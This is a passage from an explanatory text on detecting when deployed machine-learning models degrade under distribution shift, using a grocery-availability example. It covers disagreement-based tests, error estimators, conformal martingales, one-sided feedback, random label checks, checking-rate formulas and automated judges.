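Old data may not be enough to answer some questions. Suppose the grocery service starts selling frozen meals, which hardly appear in its records. Many models could fit those records equally well but give different answers about frozen meals, so at least some of them must be wrong. Models that fit the records well must mostly agree about spaghetti, because the records include plenty of data on it.

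Detectron (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) turns this into a test. It trains more models to agree with the deployed one on the training data and to disagree with it as much as possible on a batch of new inputs. It then compares that disagreement with the disagreement the same procedure produces on familiar inputs. A service must therefore keep its training data and do more training each time it runs the test, as Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

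Their own method, D3M, does all its training in advance:

1. The last layer of the deployed network produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set. The prediction is the answer with the highest average probability.
2. From a random batch of held-out inputs, the monitor draws many sets of scores. For each set, it picks answers at random according to the resulting probabilities and counts how often they differ from the deployed model's predictions. It records the highest disagreement rate, and repeats this for many batches.
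3. It does the same with a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is in, say, the top 10% of the recorded rates.

The probability that a randomly drawn answer differs from the prediction is one minus the prediction's own probability, so much of what D3M measures is low confidence. D3M flattens the scores before turning them into probabilities, because the draws would otherwise mostly agree. Nguyen and colleagues warn that too much flattening can make the monitor raise an alarm on all data, shifted or not.

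D3M was compared with other methods on three shifts known to lower accuracy: heart disease data from different hospitals, tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17), and CIFAR-10.1, the new test images that Recht and colleagues collected. Every method had a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% per batch. The table gives the percentage of batches in which each method detected the shift, for batches of 10 and 50 cases.

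| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38 | 69 | 40 | 74 | 89 | 99 |
| Detectron | 24 | 82 | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| Deep ensemble | 13 | 64 | 33 | 68 | 14 | 82 |
| Classifier test on inputs | 15 | 98 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 59 |
| Kernel test on inputs | 9 | 27 | 24 | 5 | 42 | 69 |

The classifier test trains a small model to tell old inputs from new ones, and the kernel test compares them using the maximum mean discrepancy. On 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, neither test detected shifts more often than the 10% expected from random alarms, because the new images look so much like the old ones. D3M and Detectron, which are sensitive to how hard the images are for the model, detected most of these shifts.

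D3M was less reliable than it looks from the averages. On the heart data, its detection rate was lower with 20 cases (25%) than with 10, and with 50 cases it had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. The false-alarm rate also applies to each batch, so a service that tested one batch a day would expect a false alarm about every ten days.

To test D3M on a harmless shift, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. The model lost little or no accuracy in later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added patients from other age groups, accuracy fell clearly and every method raised alarms.

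They also prove guarantees for an idealized D3M with two possible answers, assuming that the correct answer to each input stays the same, which rules out concept shift. The guarantee of few false alarms applies to shifts where models that did equally well on the old data disagree with the deployed model no more on the new inputs than on the old ones. It does not cover every shift that leaves accuracy unchanged. If the deployed model happened to be right about frozen meals, D3M could still raise an alarm, because other good models would disagree with it.

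Disagreement between the models is weaker evidence of increased error than the lemma suggests. Let κ be an upper limit on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new inputs give to any set of cases. Let ε be the models' small error rate on the old data. Under the lemma, more disagreement implies more error if the disagreement rate rises by at least 2(κ + ε). But the cases on which two fixed models disagree are one such set, so their share can rise by at most κ, and no shift can meet the condition. The proof therefore shows that a rise in error makes disagreement possible, but it doesn't establish that disagreement means error has risen.

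### A second model that predicts errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the size of the first model's error on a given input. This can be easier than the original task because the estimator may only need to recognize a few kinds of input on which the first model does badly, such as fresh food delivered before a holiday.

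Predicted errors are usually inaccurate in size, so the method uses them only to flag cases. With held-out cases, it picks a threshold that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. It then relies on the following inequality:

share of large errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged by mistake

The monitor can count the flags on new cases but not the mistaken ones among them, so it uses the percentage of held-out cases that were flagged by mistake. Suppose the estimator flags 4% of held-out grocery orders, made up of 3.3% where the prediction was wrong and 0.7% where it was right. If the estimator later flags 12% of orders, at least 12 − 0.7 = 11.3% of predictions are wrong, provided mistaken flags have not become more common. That is above the service's 10% limit, so the monitor would raise an alarm. In practice, it first subtracts margins for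 chance, using a time-uniform bound like the one Podkopaev and Ramdas use for known outcomes.

A more sensitive version compares the estimated share of correctly flagged errors with the same share on the held-out cases. The mistaken flags then cancel out, so the alarm sounds when the share of flagged cases rises by more than the tolerance. In the example, this happens at 9%.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the sensitive version on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and a health survey. They removed most cases of one kind from the training data and gradually reintroduced them during monitoring, which produced thousands of shifts. To decide which shifts were harmful, they ran the same test with the true errors. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor, which averaged the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its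 alarms were false. The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors.

Naturally occurring shifts were harder to detect. Models trained on one American state's 2014 census data predicted income in the other states over five years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The averaging monitor detected only 1%. Any rise in error, however small, counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been unimportant.

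The guarantee on false alarms assumes that mistaken flags don't become more common after the shift. A shift breaks this assumption if it brings in more cases that look difficult but aren't. For example, customers might order more fresh food just as the stores improve their fresh deliveries. When Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption against known outcomes, it held in only about half of the shifts, though the violations were small, often less than one percentage point. They also show how to correct the bound if the size of the violation is known, but finding that size requires outcomes from after the shift.

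This objection applies to every proxy in this section. Tests on old data show that confidence, disagreement or predicted error used to go together with real error, but the service also needs to find out whether they still do. After the supplier's change, for example, the estimator still flags 4% of orders. Its lower bound of 3.3% wrong predictions remains correct, but the real error rate is 15%.

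### Betting on ranks

Conformal test martingales test whether a sequence of cases is exchangeable, meaning that any other order of the same cases would be equally likely. A change in the distribution breaks this, because the later cases then differ from the earlier ones. The method has four steps:

1. Give each case a score for how typical it is, using a rule called a conformity function. The score may use only the input, or the outcome as well.
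2. Compute the share of cases so far with a lower score than the new case, breaking ties at random. This is the new case's p-value. If the cases are exchangeable, p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Bet as in the method of Timans and colleagues, starting with a wealth of 1, but bet that the p-values are not evenly spread. For example, multiply the wealth by 1.5 when a p-value is below 0.5, and by 0.5 otherwise.
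4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which again limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α.

The two multipliers average 1, so the bet makes no money on average when the p-values are evenly spread. If new cases suddenly look so odd that 90% of their p-values are below 0.5, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.5 = 0.30 per case, and the wealth reaches 100 after about 16 cases. The signal fades with time because each case is compared with all earlier ones, which include more and more cases of the new kind.

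The bets depend only on the scores, so they can miss a shift that leaves the scores' distribution unchanged. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a large shift of this kind. The cases were pairs (x, y) from a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on (0, 0), with a correlation of 0.5. The score was the true probability density of y given x, which depends only on how far y is from x/2. In one run, the centre moved to (2, 2) after 10,000 cases, and the wealth rose above 10^255. In another, the centre moved to (20, 10). The old and new cases formed two completely separate clusters, but the wealth fell because 10 is half of 20, so y was typically as far from x/2 as before.

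This was a pure covariate shift. As Hallberg Szabadváry points out, predictions of y remained as valid and precise as before, so not raising an alarm was right for anyone who cared only about broken predictions.

Another shift of this kind did break the model. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and used its confidence as the score. He then replaced each digit in a test sequence with a handwritten letter, chosen at random from the five letters with the closest scores to that digit's. The classifier could answer only with digits, so it misclassified every letter, yet the martingale's wealth followed the same path as it did on real digits.

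The letters were chosen so that the monitor would miss the shift, whereas an ordinary sequence of letters made the wealth grow exponentially. The experiment shows that such a shift is possible and that somebody who knows the score could create one on purpose, but not that one is likely to happen by accident. A pure concept shift needs no such selection to go undetected. For example, the supplier's new timetable leaves every score based on the orders unchanged.

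Hallberg Szabadváry also splits the size of any shift into a detectable and a hidden part. Measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D,

D(old cases, new cases) = D(old scores, new scores) + average over s of D(old cases with score s, new cases with score s)

A monitor that reduces each case to one score can detect only shifts that change the distribution of that score. If grocery customers switch from pasta to pet food and the model is equally confident about both, the distribution of confidence scores stays the same and the monitor misses the shift entirely.

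No part of a specified shift stays hidden if the score is that shift's likelihood ratio, which is how common a case is after the shift divided by how common it was before. For the swing to fresh food, fresh items score 0.8/0.2 = 4 and packaged items score 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Items with the same score all become more or less common by the same factor, so the shift changes how often each score occurs but not the mix of items within a score. But the service has to know in advance which shift to expect. This score still misses a switch from pasta to pet food, because both are packaged and score 0.25. The supplier's new timetable doesn't change how common any order is, so every order has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only a score that includes outcomes could detect the change.

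Hallberg Szabadváry speculates that a set of such scores, each aimed at a different shift, might be more robust. But separate tests would have to split the allowed false-alarm rate between them, which makes small changes harder to detect.

### Models that adapt while in use

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model updates its parameters on new inputs without outcomes, often guided by its own predictions. A common method, TENT, adjusts the model to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes it more confident. This often improves accuracy on distorted images, but the model may also reinforce its own mistakes until it collapses and gives the same answer to every input.

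Confidence is a risky signal for such a model, because adaptation raises it whether or not the predictions improve. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore keep 1,000 old cases with known outcomes. After each update, they run the new version of the model on these cases and choose the confidence threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The monitor then counts how many new predictions fall below the threshold. With right-or-wrong scoring,

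error rate = share uncertain − share uncertain but right + share confident but wrong

The last two terms are unknown on new cases. The monitor drops the last term and estimates the share of predictions that are uncertain but right from the original model's results on old cases. This gives a lower bound on the error rate as long as that share has not risen by more than the share of predictions that are confident but wrong. This condition is weaker than the one Amoukou and colleagues need, because errors the monitor misses can offset mistaken flags. The monitor then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to this bound.

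Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods. Under heavy noise in photographs, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for all four. It raised no alarm on photographs without noise, or on satellite images from later years, where the risk rose but stayed within the tolerance of 5 points. The bound was nearly as tight as one computed from outcomes. In an example with gradually increasing noise, the method of Amoukou and colleagues gave a much looser bound on the plain error rate, and its assumption did not hold.

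To cause a collapse, Schirmer and colleagues ran TENT with a very high learning rate until the model put every image in the same class. The monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards, probably because a collapsed model also gets most of the old cases wrong. In this test, the model had changed as well as its inputs. A monitor can use old outcomes to detect a fault in the model, but not a change in the right answers.

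When adaptation changed only the network's last layer, the confidence signal was too weak to raise an alarm, even under severe shifts. A different proxy, the distance to the nearest class's typical features, worked better. The assumption also failed throughout when the model did not adapt and the noise was heavy. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that verifying the assumption requires outcomes from the new data.

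A monitor's statistical assumption can fail even when outcomes are available. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied forecasting systems that correct themselves as the true values arrive and use the same errors to run a conformal test martingale. Each forecast covers 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 values they are judged against. This makes their errors strongly related, so the test's scores are not exchangeable and its limit on false alarms no longer applies.

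Han and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation where nothing changed. When every forecast had fresh values, 2 or 3 of 60 runs raised an alarm, in line with the 5% limit. When consecutive forecasts shared values, 58 or 59 of 60 did. On real data, including electricity use, weather and traffic, all 135 runs without added corruption raised at least one alarm. Some of these alarms may reflect real changes, but when the researchers used only every 96th score, so that the forecasts no longer overlapped, the share of sequences with an alarm fell from about 65% to 4%.

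Adaptation also hid real changes from the monitor. The adapting system adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors no longer gave a clear signal. The errors of the original, frozen model stayed high, so a team can keep that model running alongside the adapting one and monitor its errors too. Comparing the two models may also show that adaptation isn't worthwhile. When the true values arrived with a realistic delay, the adapting system forecast less accurately than the frozen model in 29 of 30 evaluations.

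## Which predictions to verify, and how often

No monitor can detect a pure concept shift from inputs alone, so the grocery service also needs outcomes. Workers already report many of these when they look for items on the shelves. But they look only for items that customers have ordered, and the app hides any item that the model predicts is missing. Suppose the supplier used its afternoon timetable throughout December and the service retrained the model on December's orders, so the app now hides spaghetti in the mornings. In January the supplier returns to overnight deliveries, and spaghetti is back on the shelf at nine. Customers can't order it, so no worker looks for it, and the model's mistake never appears in the records.

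### Feedback from one side only

Lenders have the same problem. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. It will see defaults if it lends too freely, but if it refuses people who would have repaid, it gets no outcome that could correct the mistake. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris et al., 2023) gives hiring as another example, since an employer doesn't see how rejected candidates would have done the job.

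The name "apple tasting" comes from *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992), in which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long described this kind of feedback. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a learner in a packaging plant who looks at apples one by one and can find out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. In the usual formal version, the learner predicts 1 or 0 for each case and receives the true answer only after predicting 1.

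One-sided feedback can lead to more mistakes even without noise or change. Suppose one rule from a known set is always right. With full feedback, the lowest expected number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee over T cases either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to T, depending on the set of rules. *Apple Tasting* (2023) proves that with one-sided feedback, this number can also grow in proportion to √T.

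Suppose a bank receives applications from 1,000 trades, one trade after another, with 1,000 applicants in each. It knows that everyone in at most one trade will repay, and that nobody else will. If a credit bureau reported how refused applicants fared elsewhere, the bank could refuse everyone until it heard of one who repaid, and would make at most one mistake in a million cases. Without the bureau, it has to lend to somebody in a trade to learn anything about it. If it tries k trades on average when none is creditworthy, it makes at least k mistakes on average. It must also try some trade with a probability of at most k/1,000. If that trade is the good one, the bank wrongly refuses at least 1,000 − k people on average. Since either k or 1,000 − k is at least 500, the bank makes at least 500 mistakes on average in one of these two cases, whatever its strategy.

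Most early algorithms for this problem decided at random when to taste. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that if some rule in the set is always right and a randomized learner could succeed, a deterministic learner can too.

Noise biases estimates when bad results stop further testing. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose a bank makes ten loans in each of many trades, all with a true default rate of 10%, and stops lending to any trade with three or more defaults. About 7% of the trades reach three by bad luck, and the bank's estimates for them average 32% and stay there. Another 35% have no defaults, so the bank's estimates for them start too low, but it keeps lending to them and the estimates rise to 10%. In the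 end, its average estimate over all trades is about 11.5%.

The bank therefore corrects its overly optimistic estimates but not its overly pessimistic ones. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that some bias remains even if a learner samples an unpromising option less often instead of dropping it. Slower learning reduces this bias because one bad run matters less. But Denrell and March point out that a slow learner also stays longer with options that really are poor.

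### Outcomes that the prediction changes

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome used to verify it. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent deterioration in 30 of the 60. The other 30 deteriorate, so the alert appears right 30% of the time instead of 60%. If the doctors trust the model less and treat only a random half of the flagged patients, they prevent about 15 cases, and the alert appears right 45% of the time. A monitor that relied on these figures would report that the model had become invalid when treatment improved, and that it had become more accurate when doctors ignored its alerts.

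Acting on a prediction can change the outcome, an effect known in the literature as performativity. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes it for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors who trust the model arrange more follow-up for patients with a high predicted risk, which can prevent their return.

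One simple response is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment cannot have changed. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines when this works. Untreated patients are mostly those with a low predicted risk, which can distort the measured error rate. Suppose a model correctly puts 900 patients at a 10% risk and flags another 100 at a 60% risk. If its predictions are treated as yes or no, they are wrong for 90 of the first group and 40 of the second, or 13% overall. If doctors treat 80 of the flagged patients, the 920 untreated ones include about 98 errors, or 10.7%. The measured error rate therefore falls as doctors trust the model more and treat more of the patients it flags, even though the model has not improved.

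Feng and colleagues therefore compare outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. If doctors choose whom to treat from the prediction alone, about 60% of the untreated flagged patients still deteriorate, however few there are. The same holds if doctors also use other recorded facts, as long as the monitor accounts for them. This condition is called conditional exchangeability.

In practice, doctors also notice things that nobody records. If 60% of flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment and doctors treat those who look sickest, perhaps only 40% of the rest deteriorate. The monitor can still detect a change if this 20-point gap stays the same, because a rise from 60% to 75% among all flagged patients then appears as a rise from 40% to 55% among the untreated ones. A hospital can't confirm from its untreated patients alone that the gap is constant, or that doctors base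 treatment only on recorded information.

In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that too much trust in a model can delay detection of a break. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the true risk had changed most among high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few of those patients remained untreated. When the change was equally large among low-risk patients, trust made little difference. The monitor also lost power when doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded factor. In the worst case, when this happened at the same time as the break, power fell by 30%.

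Feng and colleagues also tried the method on past records from a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The model was trained on operations up to May 2019, and monitoring started that December. The monitor's running score began to climb in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. Possible causes include the different mix of patients during the pandemic and a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs. The evidence is only suggestive, because they allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm and assumed that treatment depended only on predicted risk.

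### Random checks

If doctors treat every flagged patient, no untreated ones remain to compare, and statistics cannot supply the missing outcomes. Somebody has to obtain them on purpose, and the safest way to choose the cases is at random. Let q_i be the probability that case i gets a check. The estimate of the risk over n cases is

(1/n) × Σ loss_i / q_i, summed over the checked cases

A case with a 1-in-20 chance of being checked counts 20 times if the service checks it and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased, as long as every case has some chance of being checked and the service knows that chance.

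Suppose customers want 10,000 items, and the grocery model predicts that 9,000 are on the shelf and 1,000 are missing. Workers look for the 9,000 and fail to find 400, an error rate of 4.4% for those items. The app normally hides the 1,000 items predicted missing, but it offers a random 5% of them, and workers find 20 of these 50. Each item found represents 20 hidden items, so about 400 of the 1,000 were on the shelf. The estimated error rate for all 10,000 items is therefore (400 + 400)/10,000, or 8%, give or take 0.7 percentage points from sampling.

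These checks cost £150 if each failure costs £5, because thirty customers ordered something that wasn't there. If the service instead sent workers to look for the 50 hidden items at 10 pence each, it would pay £5 and no customers would be disappointed.

A bank can only learn whether people repay by lending to them. Suppose a repaid loan earns £100, a default loses £1,000, and 30% of the applicants whom the bank refuses would default. Lending to these applicants as a check would lose the bank £230 per loan on average, or £23,000 for 100 loans. It could save money by testing only applicants just below its threshold, but it would learn nothing about applicants further below it.

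In medicine the obstacle is usually ethical. A hospital can't withhold treatment from high-risk patients just to test its software. Feng and colleagues mention a milder design, which hides the model's recommendation for randomly chosen patients "when it is deemed ethical". Doctors then treat those patients as they would have without the model. The outcomes still reflect treatment but not the model's influence, so this is a fair test of a model that predicts what happens under ordinary care. Where even this is unacceptable, Feng and colleagues suggest adding data from other sources and warning staff not to rely too much on the model, so that who gets treated varies more.

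### How often to check

More checks find a break sooner but cost more. A deliberately simple model illustrates how to balance the two. The service checks each prediction with probability q at a cost of c per check, so checking costs cq per prediction on average. Breaks occur at a rate of r per prediction. The detector needs m checked cases to find a break, which takes m/q predictions, and each of these costs an extra D. In total,

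cost per prediction = cq + rDm/q

The slope of this cost with respect to q is c − rDm/q². Setting it to zero gives the cheapest rate:

q = √(rDm/c)

At this rate, the service spends as much on checks as it loses to undetected breaks.

Let the cost of one wrong prediction be 1. Suppose a break comes once in 100,000 predictions and raises the error rate by 10 percentage points, so r = 0.00001 and D = 0.1. CUSUM needs about 131 checked cases to detect it. If a check costs half as much as an error, then c = 0.5 and

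q = √(0.00001 × 0.1 × 131 / 0.5) ≈ 0.016

The service should check about 1.6% of its predictions. With 5,000 orders a day, this is about 81 checks a day, and the detector finds a break after about a day and a half. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Share to check | Predictions before detection | Cost per 100 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6% | 8,100 | 1.6 |
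| Check costs 0.02 (10 pence against £5) | 8.1% | 1,600 | 0.3 |
| One break in 1,000,000 predictions | 0.5% | 25,600 | 0.5 |
| Smaller break, from 5% to 8% (D = 0.03, m = 1,140) | 2.6% | 43,600 | 2.6 |

Because of the square root, the service doesn't need to know r precisely. If breaks are four times as common as it assumed, it checks half as often as it should, and its costs are only 25% above the minimum. But if it assumes that r is zero, then q = 0 and it never checks. The service that stopped checking its spaghetti after 49 correct predictions made this assumption.

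The smaller break requires more checking, because the number of cases needed to detect it grows faster than the harm per prediction shrinks. It is also close to the size at which monitoring stops being worthwhile. If the service never checked, its losses from such a break would be at most 3 per 100 predictions, hardly more than the 2.6 at the best checking rate.

The formula fails when breaks come faster than the detector can find them. With a break every 100 predictions, it gives a checking rate of 51%, but detection would take about 256 predictions, and two more breaks would occur in that time. Such a service does better to retrain continually. The formula also fails when rDm is larger than c, because q would exceed 100%. In that case, the service should check every prediction.

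The formula assumes that breaks are sudden, equally likely at any time and all the same size. If a supplier changes its timetable every December, for example, the service has good reason to check more then. CUSUM guarantees an average of at least 10,000 checks between false alarms, so if each false alarm costs F to investigate, the service should add up to F/10,000 to c. Slow repairs increase the cost of each break but don't change the best q, because the increase doesn't depend on the checking rate. The calculation minimizes average cost, which is a poor guide when a single undetected break could be catastrophic.

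### Choosing the cases

The service can make fewer checks by sampling some categories at a higher rate than others. The grocery model errs on 2.5% of packaged goods and 15% of fresh food, so the outcome of a fresh food check is less predictable and more informative. To estimate the overall risk from a fixed number of checks, the service should use about 36% of them on fresh food, although fresh food makes up only 20% of orders. It then weights each category's error rate by that category's share of orders. This gives the same precision as random checks with 19% fewer cases.

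But the best allocation was based on the old error rates, so it becomes less efficient when the model starts making errors elsewhere. After the supplier's change, the model errs on 15% of packaged goods as well, and the uneven plan needs about 12% more cases than random checks for the same precision.

A service can also choose when to check. *MLHOps* (2023), a survey of machine learning in health care, lists three policies. Periodic querying checks a batch of cases on a fixed schedule. Request-and-Reverify checks a batch whenever a measure of drift passes a threshold. MLDemon checks periodically and also estimates the model's accuracy as a linear function of changes in the data. According to *MLDemon* (2021), the system combines unlabelled data with a few expert labels and decides, within a budget, when to request more labels.

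If the promotion on tinned goods changed the mix of orders, Request-and-Reverify would request a batch of checks, which would show that the model was still sound. This is better than raising an alarm straight away. But if it measured drift using only inputs, it would request no checks after the supplier's change, because the orders stay the same. The regular checks of the other two policies could still reveal the break.

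Some systems request labels where the model is least confident, which is risky because a model can stay confident after the correct answers change. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, tested one such system, ECHO, on Sine, an artificial stream of 16,000 cases. Partway through, the correct answer to every case was reversed. ECHO requested labels for only 0.03% of the cases, or about five, because its classifier was rarely unsure.

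Pham and colleagues developed an alternative, CDSeer, with the telecommunications company Ericsson. It chooses cases without using the model's confidence:

1. CDSeer sorts the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar inputs.
2. An expert labels one case from each cluster, and CDSeer keeps the latest 15 labels.
3. An algorithm spreads these labels to similar cases, and a second model, the inspector, learns from the result.
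4. A detector related to CUSUM raises an alarm when the deployed model and the inspector disagree more often.

The table compares CDSeer with ECHO and with the Page-Hinkley test, which used every true label. Router is an Ericsson dataset for predicting network congestion, and it contains two concept shifts caused by equipment upgrades. The Sine dataset also has two concept shifts.

| Stream | Detector | Cases labelled | Alarms that were right | Changes found |
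|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Page-Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Router | ECHO | 48.1% | 14.3% | 100% |
| Router | CDSeer | 0.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Sine | Page-Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Sine | ECHO | 0.03% | 100% | 50% |
| Sine | CDSeer | 0.6% | 48.1% | 80% |

CDSeer makes impressively few label requests, and they are predictable enough for experts to plan for. On the Router data it made 80 requests, each for one or more labels, while ECHO made 22,459. The accuracy figures are less certain, because they come from five runs with two changes per stream.

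CDSeer probably works best for large changes that affect whole clusters. Fifteen random labels would include about one error at an error rate of 5% and two at 15%, so the inspector could hardly detect such a rise unless the errors were concentrated in a few kinds of case. One label per cluster also gives a poor direct estimate of the error rate. If packaged goods formed one cluster and fresh food another, equal numbers of labels would give an estimate of 8.75% instead of 5%, unless the service weighted them by cluster size. CDSeer also lets experts swap a case for an easier one from the same cluster. This saves time, but it could hide errors if the model is also more accurate on those cases.

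### Adding estimated labels to true ones

CDSeer trusts its inspector's labels, which may be wrong. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a few true labels to correct such errors. At each step, a second model supplies synthetic labels for many unchecked cases, and the monitor combines them with the checked ones:

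estimated risk = η × A + (B − η × C)

A is the deployed model's error rate on the unchecked cases, judged by the synthetic labels. B is its error rate on the checked cases, judged by the true labels, and C is its error rate on the same checked cases, judged by the synthetic ones. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model.

Suppose the grocery service checks 100 orders and has synthetic labels for 1,500 others. According to the synthetic labels, the deployed model is wrong on 12% of the unchecked orders and 10% of the checked ones. Its true error rate on the checked orders is 15%, so the synthetic labels understated it by 5 points. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%.

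If the service picks the checked orders at random, A and C are equal on average, so they cancel and leave the true risk. The only other requirement is that the monitor choose η from earlier data. The monitor then computes a time-uniform lower bound from these estimates and applies the same alarm rule as supervised risk monitoring, which uses only true labels. The limit on false alarms therefore holds however bad the second model is.

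The second model's quality does affect the speed of detection. Good synthetic labels make the estimate less noisy, which tightens the bound. But using synthetic labels also widens the estimate's possible range from between 0 and 1 to between −η and 1 + η, which loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues show that the method is faster only if the reduction in noise outweighs the effect of the wider range. They also adjust η to recent data, so that the monitor relies less on the second model if it proves uninformative.

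In their image and language-model experiments, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, and the limit on false alarms was 25%. An image classifier received increasingly noisy photographs, and a larger network supplied the synthetic labels. The running risk passed its limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and supervised risk monitoring raised one at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor, which uses no true labels after deployment, raised none during the test.

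In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. They introduced harder questions from step 200, and the running risk passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and 530 without them. In a separate test, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

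The telecommunications experiment simulated a base station with 16 antennas receiving signals from a phone. As the phone moves, the station's description of the radio channel becomes outdated, and a neural network decodes more symbols wrongly. The phone sent one extra symbol known in advance with every 32 unknown ones, which gave the monitor one true label per block. The monitor also used the network's own outputs as synthetic labels, and the alarm again came earlier on average than with true labels alone.

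These gains are modest. The delay, measured from when the risk passed its limit, fell by 20% for the images (from 200 steps to 160) and by 12% for the language model (from 250 to 220). In the checking-rate formula, the lowest total cost is proportional to √m, so reducing m by 20% lowers that cost by about 11%, not counting the cost of running the second model. The saving may still be worthwhile for a service that already has a suitable model.

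### Automated judges

In the language-model experiment, the second model acts as an automated judge, which grades another model's answers. A judge costs much less than an expert, so a service could use one to check every answer. These checks are less useful if the judge makes the same mistakes as the model.

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the grocery model's right answers and catches some fixed share of its wrong ones. The table shows the error rate the judge would report before and after the supplier's change, when the true rate rises from 5% to 15%. The last column shows how many ordinary true checks would be as informative as one true check combined with the judge. It uses Zhang and colleagues' formula for the best η after the change, with 15 judged cases for each true check.

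| Share of errors the judge catches | Reported error rate before | Reported error rate after | Value of one true check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.8% | 16.3% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 6.8% | 10.3% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.0 |

The judge in the last row rejects wrong answers no more often than right ones. Its estimate of the error rate is correct before the change and stays the same afterwards, so a service that relied on it would not detect the problem. Collecting more judgements would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. A judge could easily behave like this if it had learned from the same old orders as the model, because it too would predict spaghetti at nine in the morning.

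Checks against true labels would reveal the problem by showing errors that the judge had accepted, but the judge would then add nothing to those checks. In the image experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a monitor with an inaccurate second model performed about as well as one using true labels alone when η was adjustable, but could be slower when η was fixed.

Better judges led to earlier alarms in their language-model experiment. With an adjustable η, the alarm came on average at step 509 when the judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from the same family as the monitored one, at step 472 with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger model from that family, and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. These results fit the idea that a judge from another developer shares fewer errors with the monitored model, but they don't establish it, because GPT-4.1 was also the strongest judge and the larger Qwen model did nearly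 as well.

A model can sometimes supply the labels used to check it. When Zhang and colleagues used the image classifier's own predictions as synthetic labels, with a loss that accounted for its confidence, the alarm came at step 760 instead of 790. This worked because noisy images lowered the classifier's confidence. The supplier's new timetable would not affect the grocery model's confidence, so that model's own predictions would not help detect the change. A useful source of labels would need information from after the change, such as the current delivery timetable or a photograph of the shelf.

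## Whether AI agents notice that their environment has changed

The grocery model can't check its own predictions, but an AI agent can do some checking itself. The agent's language model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result and chooses the next action. Training leaves the model with many assumptions about tools, files and rules, for example that a folder accepts new files. These assumptions are part of its learned mapping, and they can go out of date while the model stays the same. But each action depends on what the agent has read so far, so the agent can adjust its actions during a task without retraining.

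Suppose the grocery service has an agent that reads the supplier's delivery file every morning and decides which items the app should offer. It could learn of a change in four ways:

- It gets an error message, because the supplier has renamed the file and the command that opens it fails.
- It makes an unexpected observation. The file opens but lists no pasta deliveries before noon.
- Its reward falls. The service scores the agent on refunds, and the score gets worse.
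- It repeats an old test. It asks a worker to look for spaghetti at nine, as it did last month, and gets a different answer.

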